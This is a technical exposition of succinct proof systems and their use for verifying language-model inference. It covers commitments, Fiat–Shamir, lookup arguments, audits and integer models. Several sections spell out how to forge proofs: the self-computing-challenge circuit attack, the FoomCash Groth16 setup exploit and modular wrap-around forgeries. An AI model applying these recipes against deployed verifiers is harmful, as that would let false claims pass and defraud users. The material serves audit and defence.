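At the end of a sum-check, the verifier needs the value of a multilinear extension at a random point. For the table 5, 1, 2, 7 and the point (3, 4), this value was 88. Since 88 isn't an entry in the table, the prover can't show it by opening the Merkle tree. A polynomial commitment lets the prover commit to a polynomial and later prove its value at any point the verifier chooses.

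Hash-based schemes do this by folding the table in half once per variable, as the fast sum-check provers do. The entries whose labels end in 0 are (5, 2), and those whose labels end in 1 are (1, 7). Combining the two pairs with weights 1 − 4 = −3 and 4 gives (−11, 22). Combining these two numbers with weights 1 − 3 = −2 and 3 gives 22 + 66 = 88.

The prover commits to every folded table, and the verifier checks the folds at random places. Spot checks of the plain tables would usually miss a single wrong entry, so the prover encodes the tables first. It treats the N entries as the coefficients of a polynomial in one variable and lists its values at 2N points. Changing one entry changes more than half of the list. The points come in pairs, ω and −ω, and the two values at each pair determine one value in the next, folded list. The verifier can therefore check a fold by opening a few pairs. Sable's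 verifier checks 153 random places. In a real protocol, the folding weights come from fresh random challenges, and a further sum-check connects the result to the value the verifier asked for.

Pairing-based schemes use division instead. Suppose the prover has committed to f(X) = X² + 3X + 1 and claims that f(3) = 19. If the claim is true, X − 3 must divide f(X) − 19 = X² + 3X − 18, and it does, with quotient X + 6. If the prover had claimed a false value such as 20, the division would leave a remainder.

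The verifier checks the division at a single point τ that nobody knows. In a setup ceremony, the participants generate τ, publish its powers in an encoded form that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and delete τ. The prover uses the encoded powers to calculate the encoded f(τ), which is the commitment, and the encoded τ + 6, which is the proof. The verifier then checks that f(τ) − 19 = (τ − 3)(τ + 6) using a pairing, an operation on certain elliptic curves that makes it possible to check one multiplication of encoded numbers. The commitment and the proof each consist of one or a few encoded numbers, whatever the degree of f.

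Anyone who kept τ could forge proofs, because f(τ) − 20 and τ − 3 are ordinary numbers and dividing one by the other always works. To reduce this risk, ceremonies have many participants take turns multiplying τ by a secret number of their own. The result is safe if at least one participant deletes their number.

### Challenges from a hash function

Micali's last step is an instance of the Fiat–Shamir transform, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed in 1986. The prover computes each challenge as a hash of the statement and all the messages so far, and the verifier recomputes the hashes. The prover that cheated with 45X + 77 knew in advance that the challenge would be 5. Under the transform, the challenge depends on the message, so if a prover adjusts its message to suit one challenge, the challenge changes too.

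The prover can keep trying, though. In the toy example modulo 97, it could vary its false first message until the hash gave a lucky challenge, and about a hundred tries would probably be enough. A live verifier would notice a hundred failed attempts, but nobody sees the ones a prover makes on its own computer. An error of 2^−60 may be good enough for a live conversation, because 2^30 attempts at one per second would take over 30 years and still have only about a one in a billion chance of success. It's too weak for a proof file. Thaler cites a 2020 result in which nearly 2^64 evaluations of an older hash function cost $45,000 on graphics processors. Experts therefore usually recommend at least 100 or 128 bits of security for proof files, meaning that forging a proof should take 2^100 or 2^128 steps. The primes near 2^61 in the earlier examples would be too small. Sable stores its data modulo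 a 31-bit prime but draws its sum-check challenges from a larger field with about 2^124 elements.

After the Fiat–Shamir transform, repeating a protocol with an error of 1/3 no longer makes it safe. A cheating prover can work on one run at a time, retrying until it succeeds and then moving on to the next. It needs about three tries per run, or 243 for 81 runs. To be safe after the transform, a protocol needs round-by-round soundness, which means that once the prover is defending a false claim, each challenge has only a tiny chance of letting it escape. Canetti and colleagues proved that sum-check and GKR have this property. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) describes a library for the proof checker Lean with a computer-checked proof of this for GKR. For layers of 2^20 gates, the proof gives an error bound of 100/p per layer, which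 matches the hand calculation. A second library covers the remaining step to a non-interactive proof for one GKR-based system.

Sable's round-by-round error is 2^−103. This includes 30 bits from a proof of work, a puzzle that the prover must solve before it learns which positions to open, so each retry takes more computation. A prover that computes 2^80 hashes would succeed with probability at most about 2^−23, or one in eight million.

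### The main families

The choice of commitment largely determines how a SNARK behaves. Pairing-based commitments give the smallest proofs. The smallest of all are those of Groth16, which Jens Groth published in 2016. Each consists of three encoded numbers and takes less than 200 bytes on a commonly used curve. But Groth16 needs a separate setup ceremony for every circuit, and a new one if the circuit changes even slightly. Other pairing-based systems, such as PLONK, have larger proofs but can reuse one setup for all circuits up to a certain size.

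Hash-based commitments need no secret setup, only a public hash function, but their proofs are much longer. Thaler gives more than 100 kilobytes for FRI, the best-known scheme of this type, at 100 bits of security. A less redundant encoding makes the prover about eight times faster but the proofs about four times as large.

Bulletproofs and similar schemes also avoid a secret setup and have fairly short proofs. They are secure only if it is hard to reverse the kind of encoding described above, which is called the discrete logarithm problem. Halo 2 combines Bulletproofs with PLONK's equations, though some versions replace Bulletproofs with a pairing-based commitment.

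| System | Secret setup | Proof size | Prover | Quantum computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | One per circuit | Three encoded numbers | Slow curve arithmetic | Would break it |
| Halo 2 with Bulletproofs | None | Grows with the logarithm of the computation | Slow curve arithmetic | Would break it |
| STARKs (FRI) | None | 100 kilobytes or more | Fast arithmetic, many commitments | No known attack |
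| Sum-check-based | Depends on the commitment | Depends on the commitment | Fewer commitments | Depends on the commitment |

A large quantum computer could compute discrete logarithms efficiently, which would break both the pairing-based schemes and Bulletproofs. It would only speed up the search for hash collisions, and longer hashes can make up for that.

In 2022 Thaler ranked FRI among the slowest commitments for the prover. Since then, hash-based provers have moved to 31-bit fields, where each number fits in a single machine word. Pairing-based provers can't use such small fields, because their field has to match the size of the curve's group, typically around 2^255. Sum-check also helps by reducing the work of committing, which is usually the slowest part of proving. PLONK-style and STARK provers often commit to ten or more polynomials, while a sum-check-based prover may need only one.

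A "succinct" proof is small relative to the size of the computation. A run of a large language model produces hundreds of billions of intermediate values, and Sable's proofs for three such models are between 106 and 477 MiB.

### Lookup arguments

Rounding is easy for a processor but awkward to express with polynomials. Suppose a program divides 203 by 16 and rounds the result, 12.69, to 13. The prover can show this by supplying a quotient q and a remainder r, then proving that 203 + 8 = 16q + r and that r lies between 0 and 15. The correct values are q = 13 and r = 3. Without the range check, the prover could claim q = 5 and r = 131, which also satisfy the equation.

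A lookup argument does this for many remainders at once by proving that every one of them appears in a fixed table, here the numbers from 0 to 15. In the LogUp method, the prover first commits to the number of times it used each table entry. If it looked up 3, 7 and 3, the two sides of the following equation have to agree:

1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 7) + 1/(Z − 3) = 2/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 7).

The left side has one fraction for each lookup, and the right side has one for each table entry in use. If one of the lookups were 131, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 131), and no combination of table entries could match it. The verifier tests the equation at a random Z, and a GKR protocol adds up the fractions in pairs.

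With arithmetic modulo p, a cheating prover could use the bad value 131 exactly p times. Each use adds 1/(Z − 131), so the total is p/(Z − 131), which is zero, and the bad value disappears from the sum. Sable's p is about two billion, and one long text can require 700 billion lookups, so Solberg splits them into batches of fewer than p.

The same method works for functions that have no simple equation, such as the exponential function, if the table lists inputs together with outputs. *A Separation Principle for Lookup-Based zkML* (Jo, 2026) shows that in one common type of lookup argument, the work per lookup doesn't depend on the values in the table, so a complicated function takes the same work per lookup as a simple one with a table of the same size. Large tables are still a problem, since a function of two 32-bit numbers would need 2^64 rows.

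### Zero knowledge

When the prover counted the solutions of the three-variable formula, its first message, 2X + 1, equalled 1 at X = 0 and 3 at X = 1. So the verifier also learned that three of the four solutions have x1 true. A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing beyond the truth of its statement. Formally, someone who doesn't know the secret data must be able to produce conversations that look just like the real ones.

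One way to do this is to mask the messages. Before the sum-check, the prover commits to a random polynomial and announces its total, say 62. The verifier picks a random multiplier, say 3, and they run sum-check on the original polynomial plus three times the random one. The claimed total is 4 + 3 · 62 = 190, or 93 modulo 97. Suppose the first message is 2X + 1 for the original polynomial and 40X + 11 for the random one. The prover sends (2X + 1) + 3(40X + 11), which is 25X + 34 modulo 97. Its values at 0 and 1 are 34 and 59, which add up to 93 as required. But the verifier can't work out the original message's values, 1 and 3, because any other pair that adds up to 4 could also have produced 34 and 59 with a different mask.

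The last step also needs protection, because the verifier learns a few values of the table's extension. The prover can add terms such as c·x(1 − x) to the extension, where c is random. This term is zero at x = 0 and x = 1, so the table stays the same, but the values at other points become random. The commitment must also hide its contents.

Dalal reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that VEIL, a tool from Succinct, uses masking to add zero knowledge to hash-based sum-check systems, with only about 3% more prover time. Sable has no such protection. Each of its proofs reveals a few encoded weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the whole model. Sable is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

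### Proofs about proofs

Checking a proof is itself a computation, so a prover can prove that it holds a proof the verifier would accept. This technique, called recursion, can combine a fast prover with a short final proof. The prover first makes a large proof with a fast system, then uses a slower system with small proofs to show that the large proof passes. It sends only the small proof. The slower system is practical here because checking a proof takes much less work than the original computation. If a system's verifier needs about √S steps for a circuit of S gates, checking a proof for a circuit of 2^40 gates takes about 2^20 steps, and checking a proof of that check takes about 2^10. In practice, the shrinking stops at a minimum size that depends on the system.

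*Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) uses this "proof of proof" for neural networks. For M operations on n × n matrices, the prover's time grows as M·n², while the proof size and checking time grow only with the logarithm of M·n. The second proof also hides the network's architecture. Solberg also plans a recursive layer for Sable. Sable's verifier computes 4.2 million hashes for a text of 4,096 tokens, down from 17.8 million in an earlier design, and the second proof would have to cover all 4.2 million.

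Recursion can also split up long computations. For the million-step simulation, each new proof can show that the previous proof was valid and that the program then applied the rule once more. The prover never has to hold the whole table in memory, and someone else can continue from any point. Systems that prove the execution of ordinary programs often split computations this way.

The security proof gets weaker with each level of recursion. To show that a prover knows the data behind a proof, cryptographers describe an extractor, a procedure that recovers the data by running the prover repeatedly. The number of runs multiplies with each level. Merging the proofs of a million steps in pairs takes 20 levels, so if each level requires ten runs, the extractor needs 10^20 in total. This doesn't imply an attack, but the usual argument no longer guarantees much for deep recursion.

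### What the guarantee depends on

A SNARK can't offer the unconditional soundness of GKR with a live verifier. Many different tables have the same Merkle root, so convincing proofs of false statements exist, and security depends on nobody being able to find one. That in turn depends on some or all of the following assumptions:

- Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. Merkle trees need this.
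- Nobody can compute discrete logarithms in the chosen group. Bulletproofs needs this, and pairing-based schemes need stronger versions of it.
- At least one participant in the setup ceremony deleted their secret. This applies to Groth16 and other pairing-based systems.
- The hash function behaves like a random oracle, an imaginary function that returns a fresh random answer to every new question. The usual security proofs for Fiat–Shamir need this.
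- Attackers use the group only through its standard operations. The security proof of Groth16 relies on an idealised model of this kind.

*NanoZK* (2026) describes a Halo 2-style system for language models. Its stated assumptions include the hardness of discrete logarithms in one particular group and the collision resistance of the hash function SHA-256. Its theorem also assumes that the equations for each layer faithfully describe the layer's arithmetic. A mistake in those equations would let a prover prove a wrong output without breaking the cryptography.

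The word "knowledge" in the name matters when part of the input is secret. Suppose a company publishes a hash of its model's weights and then proves that some weights with this hash produce a certain answer. Many sets of weights share any given hash, so such weights could exist for almost any answer. The company needs to prove that it knows such weights, because the only ones it can feasibly know are those it originally hashed.

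### Proofs from standard assumptions

A real hash function is a short public program, so it can't be a random oracle. Theorists have therefore tried to prove the security of short non-interactive proofs from ordinary assumptions, especially the hardness of learning with errors (LWE). LWE is the problem of finding secret numbers from many linear equations, each slightly wrong. Most cryptographers expect it to be hard even for quantum computers.

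In *SNARGs for Bounded Depth Computations and PPAD Hardness from Sub-Exponential LWE*, Jawale, Kalai and colleagues constructed hash functions that make Fiat–Shamir secure for a large class of interactive proofs, under a strong form of the LWE assumption. A SNARG is a SNARK without the knowledge requirement. Their proofs still grow with the depth of the circuit, so they don't help with the million-step simulation.

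Choudhuri, Jain and Jin (2021) removed this limit in *SNARGs for P from LWE*. Their construction covers every deterministic polynomial-time computation and needs only the standard form of the assumption. For a computation of T steps, the proof size, the checking time and the length of the public random string that the prover and verifier share all grow only as a power of log T. The string contains no secret that anyone has to delete. In theory, then, any long program on public data can have a short proof of its result without a random oracle.

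Statements about secret data are harder. "I know weights with this hash that produce this answer" is an NP statement, with the weights as its certificate. Gentry and Wichs (2010), in *Separating Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments From All Falsifiable Assumptions*, showed that the standard method of proof, a black-box reduction, can't establish the security of short non-interactive arguments for all of NP from a falsifiable assumption. An assumption is falsifiable if an efficient referee can tell whether someone has broken it. The hardness of factoring is an example, since the referee can multiply the factors. A black-box reduction shows that any successful cheating prover could be used, without looking at how it works, to break the assumption.

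The difference arises from how hard it is to recognise a successful attack. If a prover cheats about a public program, a referee can detect it by running the program. To detect cheating about an NP statement, the referee would have to know that no certificate exists, and there may be no efficient way to find out. *SNARGs under LWE via Propositional Proofs* gets around this barrier for NP problems in which false statements have short proofs of their falsity in propositional logic. Its security again rests on LWE.

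Gentry and Wichs's theorem concerns provers that choose their false statement after seeing the shared public string. Chen and Jin (2026), in *On the Impossibility of SNARGs with Short CRS*, extended the barrier to provers that must choose it beforehand, for public strings shorter than the certificate. Their result requires further hardness assumptions and covers a narrower class of reductions, but that class includes the reductions behind all known constructions from standard assumptions of ordinary strength. Because of these barriers, a company that wants to keep its weights secret currently has to rely on something like the random oracle, and the main evidence that this is secure is that attacks on well-designed systems have failed. The barriers don't show that SNARKs for NP are insecure.

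## Attacks and audits: how proof systems have accepted false claims

A verifier can accept a false claim because the protocol is flawed, a mathematical assumption behind it is wrong, or the software doesn't do what the protocol specifies. Cryptographers have found examples of all three. Most known cases are software errors, but the most surprising is a flaw in a protocol based on GKR.

### A circuit that computes its own challenge

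In January 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov published *How to Prove False Statements*, which describes an attack on a SNARK that combines GKR with a commitment and the Fiat–Shamir transform. Theorists had known for about two decades that the transform can fail for protocols designed to make it fail, but this attack worked on a standard protocol that was also used in practice.

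The transform relies on the prover not knowing a challenge until it has fixed its message. But the hash function that produces the challenges is public and can be computed inside a circuit, so an attacker can design a circuit that computes the challenge and adjusts its outputs to match.

A simplified version needs only two outputs. The prover claims that both are zero. The verifier picks a challenge r, and the rest of the protocol checks that the extension of the real outputs is zero at r. The attacker's circuit computes r itself and outputs r and r − 1. These can't both be zero, whatever the input, so the claim is false. But the extension of the outputs at r is

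(1 − r)·r + r·(r − 1) = 0.

If r is 5, for example, the outputs are 5 and 4, and −4 · 5 + 5 · 4 = 0. The false claim has passed the only check that could have detected it, and the prover can answer every later question honestly.

A live verifier would almost certainly catch this, because it picks r after the prover has committed to the input, and that commitment fixes the outputs. Under Fiat–Shamir, r is a hash of the circuit's description, the commitment to the input and the claimed outputs. The circuit can't contain a hash of its own description, since adding the hash would change the description, but it can receive the hash as part of its input. It can also compute the commitment from the input.

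The attack works only if the attacker can choose the circuit and the circuit is large and deep enough to compute the hash function. Khovratovich and colleagues show that for any circuit and any desired output, they can build another circuit that computes the same function, along with an accepting proof that it gives that output. Testing a circuit on many inputs therefore can't rule out the attack.

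None of this contradicts the security proofs in the random oracle model. A random oracle has no program, so no circuit can contain one.

One repair is to use a hash function that takes more steps to compute than any circuit the system accepts. Arnon and Yogev propose adding a new kind of proof of work to the transform in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (2025). They prove this version secure in an idealised model where attacks of this type break the ordinary transform.

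*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extends the attack beyond GKR to systems in which a program generates the equations that the prover has to satisfy. If the first challenge is a hash of the program, the program can compute that challenge while it runs. An attacker can then prepare a conversation that the verifier will accept and have the program generate equations that fit it. Variants of two well-known proof systems, Spartan and Aurora, are vulnerable. Computing the first challenge from the generated equations instead of the program fixes the problem, and Fenzi proves that the system is then as secure as the underlying protocol.

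Several cryptographers doubt that the attack on GKR will matter much in practice. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Bruce Schneier calls the circumstances "highly contrived" and expects no real-world attacks, although he considers the result important for theory. Matthew Green's blog post *How to prove false statements? (Part 1)* calls the attack real, "albeit wildly contrived". I think the practical risk depends on who writes the program. If a regulator writes it and a bank proves that it ran it, the bank has no chance to insert a copy of the proof system's hash function. But if a service accepts programs from strangers, any of them could insert one.

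Ciobotaru, Peter and colleagues (2025) list the attack next to an older design flaw that could be exploited without a strange circuit. The cryptocurrency Zcash used a pairing-based SNARK from a 2014 paper, whose setup procedure published a few encoded numbers that honest provers didn't need. With these numbers, anyone could forge proofs and create coins from nothing. Ariel Gabizon, who worked for the company behind Zcash, noticed the mistake in 2018. The company replaced the proof system that year and found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

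### A conjecture about error-correcting codes

Hash-based SNARKs depend on facts about error-correcting codes as well as on hash functions. The verifier opens only a few random entries in each encoded table. In Sable, this table is a list twice as long as the original. If a cheating prover commits to an invalid list, the chance of catching it depends on what fraction of the list's entries would have to change to make it valid.

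Folding complicates this because the errors in the two halves of the list might cancel, so a security proof has to show that they almost never do. In 2020 Eli Ben-Sasson and colleagues proved this for distances up to a limit called the Johnson bound, which is about 29% for lists like Sable's. They conjectured that it also holds for distances up to almost 50%.

The size of a hash-based proof depends largely on which limit its designers use. At a distance of 29%, a random opening misses the errors with probability about 0.71, so each bit of security requires about two openings. At 50%, it requires one. Many systems relied on the conjecture and opened about half as many places as the proven bound requires.

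In November 2025 Elizabeth Crites and Alistair Stewart disproved the conjecture, which designers had relied on, along with related conjectures behind FRI and its successors. Benjamin Diamond and Angus Gruen independently reached a similar result. The counterexamples lie close to the 50% limit, and the conjecture may still hold for some distances above 29%. The counterexamples didn't lead to forged proofs.

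The following month, the Ethereum Foundation asked teams that build proof systems for Ethereum to reach 100 bits of proven security by the end of May 2026 and 128 bits by the end of the year. Solberg also uses only proven bounds for Sable. Its 153 openings contribute about 76 bits at the Johnson bound, and the proof of work adds 30. The reported total is 103 bits rather than about 106, presumably because the proven argument does not quite reach the bound. Under the old conjecture, 77 openings would have seemed enough.

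Other assumptions may fail too. On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that the companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It didn't name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether the findings affect proof systems.

### Bugs in circuits and verifiers

The largest survey of SNARK bugs up to 2024 is *SoK: What Don't We Know?* by Stefanos Chaliasos and colleagues. They collected 141 vulnerabilities from audit reports, public disclosures and bug trackers:

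| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| The circuit, meaning the equations for a particular computation | 99 |
| The application around the proof system | 21 |
| The prover or verifier itself | 15 |
| The compiler that produces the circuit | 6 |

These numbers don't show how often each part fails, because every application has its own circuit while many applications share one prover and verifier. In about 96% of the circuit bugs, the equations allowed values that the computation could never produce. The division example in the previous section would have this bug without its range check. As *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* notes, a missing check lets a prover establish a weaker statement than intended "with probability one".

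A zkVM is a proof system that can handle any program compiled to a simple processor's instructions. Programmers who use one don't have to write circuits, but a single missing equation in the zkVM can affect every program it proves. In June 2025, RISC Zero disclosed such a bug in its zkVM. When an instruction read two registers (the processor's storage slots for numbers), a cheating prover could make the zkVM use one register's value for both. A program that should have divided 203 by 16 could appear to have divided 16 by 16.

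Earlier that year, LambdaClass, 3MI Labs and Aligned had found two bugs in SP1, Succinct's zkVM, that together allowed proofs of false statements. One involved a flag that marks a proof as covering the whole run. The equations didn't force the flag to be correct.

Bugs in verifiers often involve the Fiat–Shamir transform, because it is easy to leave something out of the hash. In a 2023 survey of open-source software, Quang Dao and colleagues found 36 implementations with this mistake, affecting 12 proof systems.

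Auditors later found a variant in a verifier for pairing-based proofs. To save time, such a verifier can combine two checks into one. If the errors in the two checks are e and f, it picks a random u and tests whether e + u·f is zero. In the faulty verifier, the last challenge, u, didn't depend on the final part of the proof, so a prover could learn u before choosing the errors. If u were 5, errors of −10 and 2 would cancel. The auditors wrote a working forgery, and the developers fixed the bug.

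Attackers got there first in the case of FoomCash, a cryptocurrency service that lost about $2.3 million in early 2026. FoomCash used Groth16. If A, B and C are the three numbers in a proof, the verifier checks that

A·B = α·β + L·γ + C·δ,

where L depends on the public input and the Greek letters stand for secret numbers from the setup ceremony. The verifier has all of these in encoded form. FoomCash's developers had skipped a step of the setup, which left γ and δ with the same default value. An attacker could then copy the encoded α and β as A and B and use −L as C. The last two terms cancel, and the proof passes for any public input. Neither the circuit nor the security proof of Groth16 was at fault.

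### Machine-checked proofs

Several teams have responded by proving their protocols secure in a proof checker, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows. One of the most complete examples is FlashProve, which produces a proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced it in November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the team used the proof checker Lean to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge.

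FlashProve has a fast C++ verifier for everyday use and a slow one written in Lean, which the team proved accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The two agreed on every test proof. This is reassuring, but an attacker would look for an unusual proof that exploits a bug in the C++ program, and ordinary tests might not include one. When a reply matters a lot, a cautious user can also run the slow verifier.

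FlashProve's prover has no formal proof of correctness. Soundness doesn't require one, because it must hold whatever the prover does. But zero knowledge, which protects the prover's secrets, depends on the prover's code, and a bug in how that code chooses random masks could leak the model's weights.

*Isabelle/STARK* (Marmsoler, 2026) uses a different proof checker, Isabelle/HOL, for a hash-based STARK-type protocol. Its main concrete theorem is about squaring a number 1,023 times in a field of 192-bit numbers. If a prover makes at most 2^20 (about a million) hash queries, the verifier accepts a false result with probability at most 2^−137.

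That figure isn't comparable with Sable's 2^−103, although it looks better. The theorem covers only attackers who compute at most a million hashes, which takes about a second. It doesn't cover zero knowledge, quantum attackers or any real hash function. The verifier opens the list 640 times, which almost certainly takes longer than doing the 1,023 squarings directly. Marmsoler's result shows that a proof checker can verify the whole argument, from polynomials to hashed challenges.

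Checking a protocol this way can also find mistakes that human readers miss. Dalal reports that when Succinct formalised one of its protocols in Lean, it found an error in 30 pages of dense mathematics. The paper's claim of perfect zero knowledge was wrong, because simulated conversations differed very slightly from real ones. The error was harmless in practice, but a similar one in a soundness proof might not be.

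### What the proof checkers haven't checked

A protocol's soundness theorem usually takes the circuit as given. It bounds the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim about the circuit's output, but someone also has to show that the output means what people think it means. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates* gives an example. To prove that an entry belongs to a Merkle tree, a circuit recomputes the hashes from the entry up to the root, and it has to check that the result at each level is an input to the hash at the next.

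A natural theorem about this circuit covers only inputs that the verifier has encoded. These inputs always connect the levels correctly, so the theorem would hold even if the circuit lacked the check. Without the check, however, a prover that supplies the input could leave the levels unconnected and attach any entry to any root. The paper therefore also proves a theorem that covers every input. Isabelle has checked only part of that argument, and the rest is an ordinary written proof.

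Some developers publish lists of the parts of their proof systems that no proof checker has verified. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which describes a proof system for commercial language-model services, includes a long list. No proof checker has confirmed that the system's circuit-building software produces the equations in the formal model. Nor has one verified the coding-theory bounds behind the system's commitments, the full zero-knowledge argument or the limits on how rounding errors spread through a language model. The rounding-error limits are supported only by tests on about four million blocks of numbers.

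FlashProve has a similar gap. It exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and running code, and according to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that all three agree. Someone has to compare the Lean statements with the paper, and the team provides an interactive viewer to help.

This comparison is easy to get wrong. For example, a reader who overlooks the limit of 2^20 hash queries in Marmsoler's theorem would believe a much stronger claim than the one Isabelle checked. In *ProofVMM*, Mickus and Petkevičius (2026) found such differences in a project that uses Lean to search for faster ways to multiply integers. The project's website marked five of its ten goals as proved, but two of the five statements covered only special cases of the intended claims.

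AI can help with the comparison, but not yet reliably. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which 17.9% of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash approved were weaker than the originals. GPT-6 Sol never approved a weakened statement, but it recognised only 52.4% of the faithful ones.

Proof checkers can have bugs too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a soundness bug in Lean and recommends extra tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code. This matters here because AI increasingly writes both the proofs and the software. For the paper on Merkle trees, AI systems drafted the written proofs and the Isabelle code under its human author's direction.

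For at least some software, it is possible to prove that the running code is secure, not just the protocol. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) proved key security properties of the messaging app Signal's protocol library at the level of machine code, without changing the software. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which Lean checked. A similar project could cover FlashProve's C++ verifier, which is probably a simpler program. But Lean can't check that the specification describes what people want. For Signal, people have to read or trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description.

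## Experiments: the exact integer model that stands in for a neural network

To prove that a neural network ran correctly, we need an exact definition of "correctly". A network's published weights and code don't fully provide one, because they usually leave the order of additions open, and in floating-point arithmetic that order can change how the result is rounded. Most proof systems for neural networks therefore prove the computation of an integer model, a whole-number version of the network in which each input has only one correct output.

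### Why the same prompt gives different replies

Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if we add the two small numbers first, we get 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. A language model adds up thousands of numbers at a time, so the order of addition can easily change the last digits of a result.

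A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token it knows, and under greedy decoding it always picks the token with the highest score. This choice involves no chance, yet the same prompt can give different replies. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 greedy runs of the model Qwen3-235B on one prompt gave 80 different replies. The replies first differed at the 103rd token. From there the model was continuing different texts, so every later token could differ too.

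Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the 2025 post behind the experiment, attributes the nondeterminism mainly to varying server load, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic) may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. A reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Servers without GPUs (graphics processors) have the same problem. Many people blame the GPU's cores, which may finish their work in an unpredictable order, but the post shows that this isn't the full explanation, because a GPU that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gives exactly the same result every time.

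Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that the same model, prompt and software give different greedy outputs on different GPUs. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, the choice of sub-networks can also depend on what else is in the batch.

Using kernels that add in the same order for every batch size removed this variation, and all 1,000 runs gave the same reply. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that software can simulate a GPU's rounding exactly. So a floating-point network can be an exact function once the chip, the kernels and the order of every addition are specified. But a proof would have to cover all the rounding inside each sum. Whole-number sums come out the same in any order, and an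 integer model needs to round each sum only once, at the end.

### From floating point to whole numbers

Sable's integer model is a good example because Solberg specifies every step. A program converts a published model in under four minutes on one GPU.

Building the integer model starts with quantization, which replaces each number with a small integer and a scale that many numbers share. Sable's weights become integers from −127 to 127, and each column of weights shares a power of two as its scale. Activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, are quantized the same way, row by row, while the model runs. For example, in the row 300, −90, 41, dividing by 2 leaves 150, which is still too large, but dividing by 4 gives 75, −22.5 and 10.25. Halves round up, so the result is 75, −22, 10. The equations also check that the next smaller power of two would not have been enough,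 because otherwise a server could choose a coarser scale and change the result.

One very large number can erase the smaller numbers in its row. If the 300 were 30,000, the rule would have to divide by 256, and the other two numbers would both become 0. Language models produce such outliers, so the conversion program applies a fixed random rotation that spreads large values across the row. It also adjusts the weights so that the network would compute the same function in exact arithmetic.

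Some steps, such as softmax, have no simple whole-number formula. Softmax uses exponentials to turn a row of attention scores into weights that add up to 1. Sable subtracts each score from the largest one and looks up the difference in a table of about eight million rounded exponentials, each between 0 and 1,024. A second table gives the reciprocal needed for softmax's division, and a third gives values of SiLU, the network's activation function. If an entry is close to a rounding boundary, the program recalculates it to 60 digits so that everyone gets the same tables.

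Chat services usually pick tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, instead of always taking the most likely one. A server that controlled the randomness could try again until it got a reply its operator wanted, so Sable computes the random seed by hashing the prompt, the weight commitment, the settings and a random number from the client. Suppose three tokens have weights 4,096, 2,048 and 1,024, which add up to 7,168. If the seed gives a point 70% of the way along, position 5,017, it selects the second token, whose interval runs from 4,096 to 6,143. Rounding gives weight 0 to any token less than about 1/8,192 as likely as the top one, so the model can never choose it. The statement being proved also fixes when the reply has to stop, because otherwise a server could cut a reply short and prove the shorter version.

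The integer model's output is undefined if certain intermediate values leave their allowed range, and an honest prover then has to give up. This never happened in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 long sequences that Solberg designed to trigger it, such as random bytes and one token repeated 4,096 times. Someone who knows the weights could still search for an input that pushes a value out of range.

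### Sums that wrap around

The proof system checks its equations modulo a prime, so a number that reaches the prime wraps around to 0. Suppose the prime is 97 and a prover has to divide 50 by 8 and round the result. As in the earlier example with 203 and 16, it supplies a quotient q and a remainder r between 0 and 7 with 50 + 4 = 8q + r. The correct answer is q = 6 and r = 6. But q = 31 and r = 0 also pass, even with the range check on r, because 8 · 31 = 248, which is 54 modulo 97. The verifier must also check that q is at most 11. Then 8q + r is at most 95, so it can't wrap around, and only the correct answer passes.

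Sable's prime is about 2.13 billion, and sums in a big model can come within a small factor of it. A dot product can add up 2^15 products of 8-bit integers, each as large as 127 · 127 = 16,129, so the total can come close to 2^29, a quarter of the prime. The total in a softmax over a million tokens can reach 2^30, half the prime. Multiplying a total that large by 4 in a later step can make it wrap around.

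In one of Solberg's examples, a step rescales a row according to the sum of its squares. If the sum is small, the step multiplies it by a power of two to bring it between 2^14 and 2^16. A sum of 130,050 is already above that range. But 130,050 · 2^14 is exactly 32,767 more than the prime, so modulo the prime the product equals 32,767, which is in range. Sable rejects this because it also checks the size of the sum before the multiplication. When Solberg removed that check, the verifier accepted the forged proof.

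Such mistakes are easy to make. Before Solberg added a similar check for another step, a random search found false values that would have passed. Another forgery, which Sable now rejects, changed every token that a small test model generated. Most of the bugs in the survey by Chaliasos and colleagues were of the same kind. Solberg proves by hand that none of Sable's equations can wrap around if the range checks hold, but no proof checker has verified the proof.

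A larger prime avoids most of this problem. FlashProve uses a 64-bit field, in which sums of this size are far below the limit, but arithmetic in a 31-bit field is faster.

### What the integer model gets wrong

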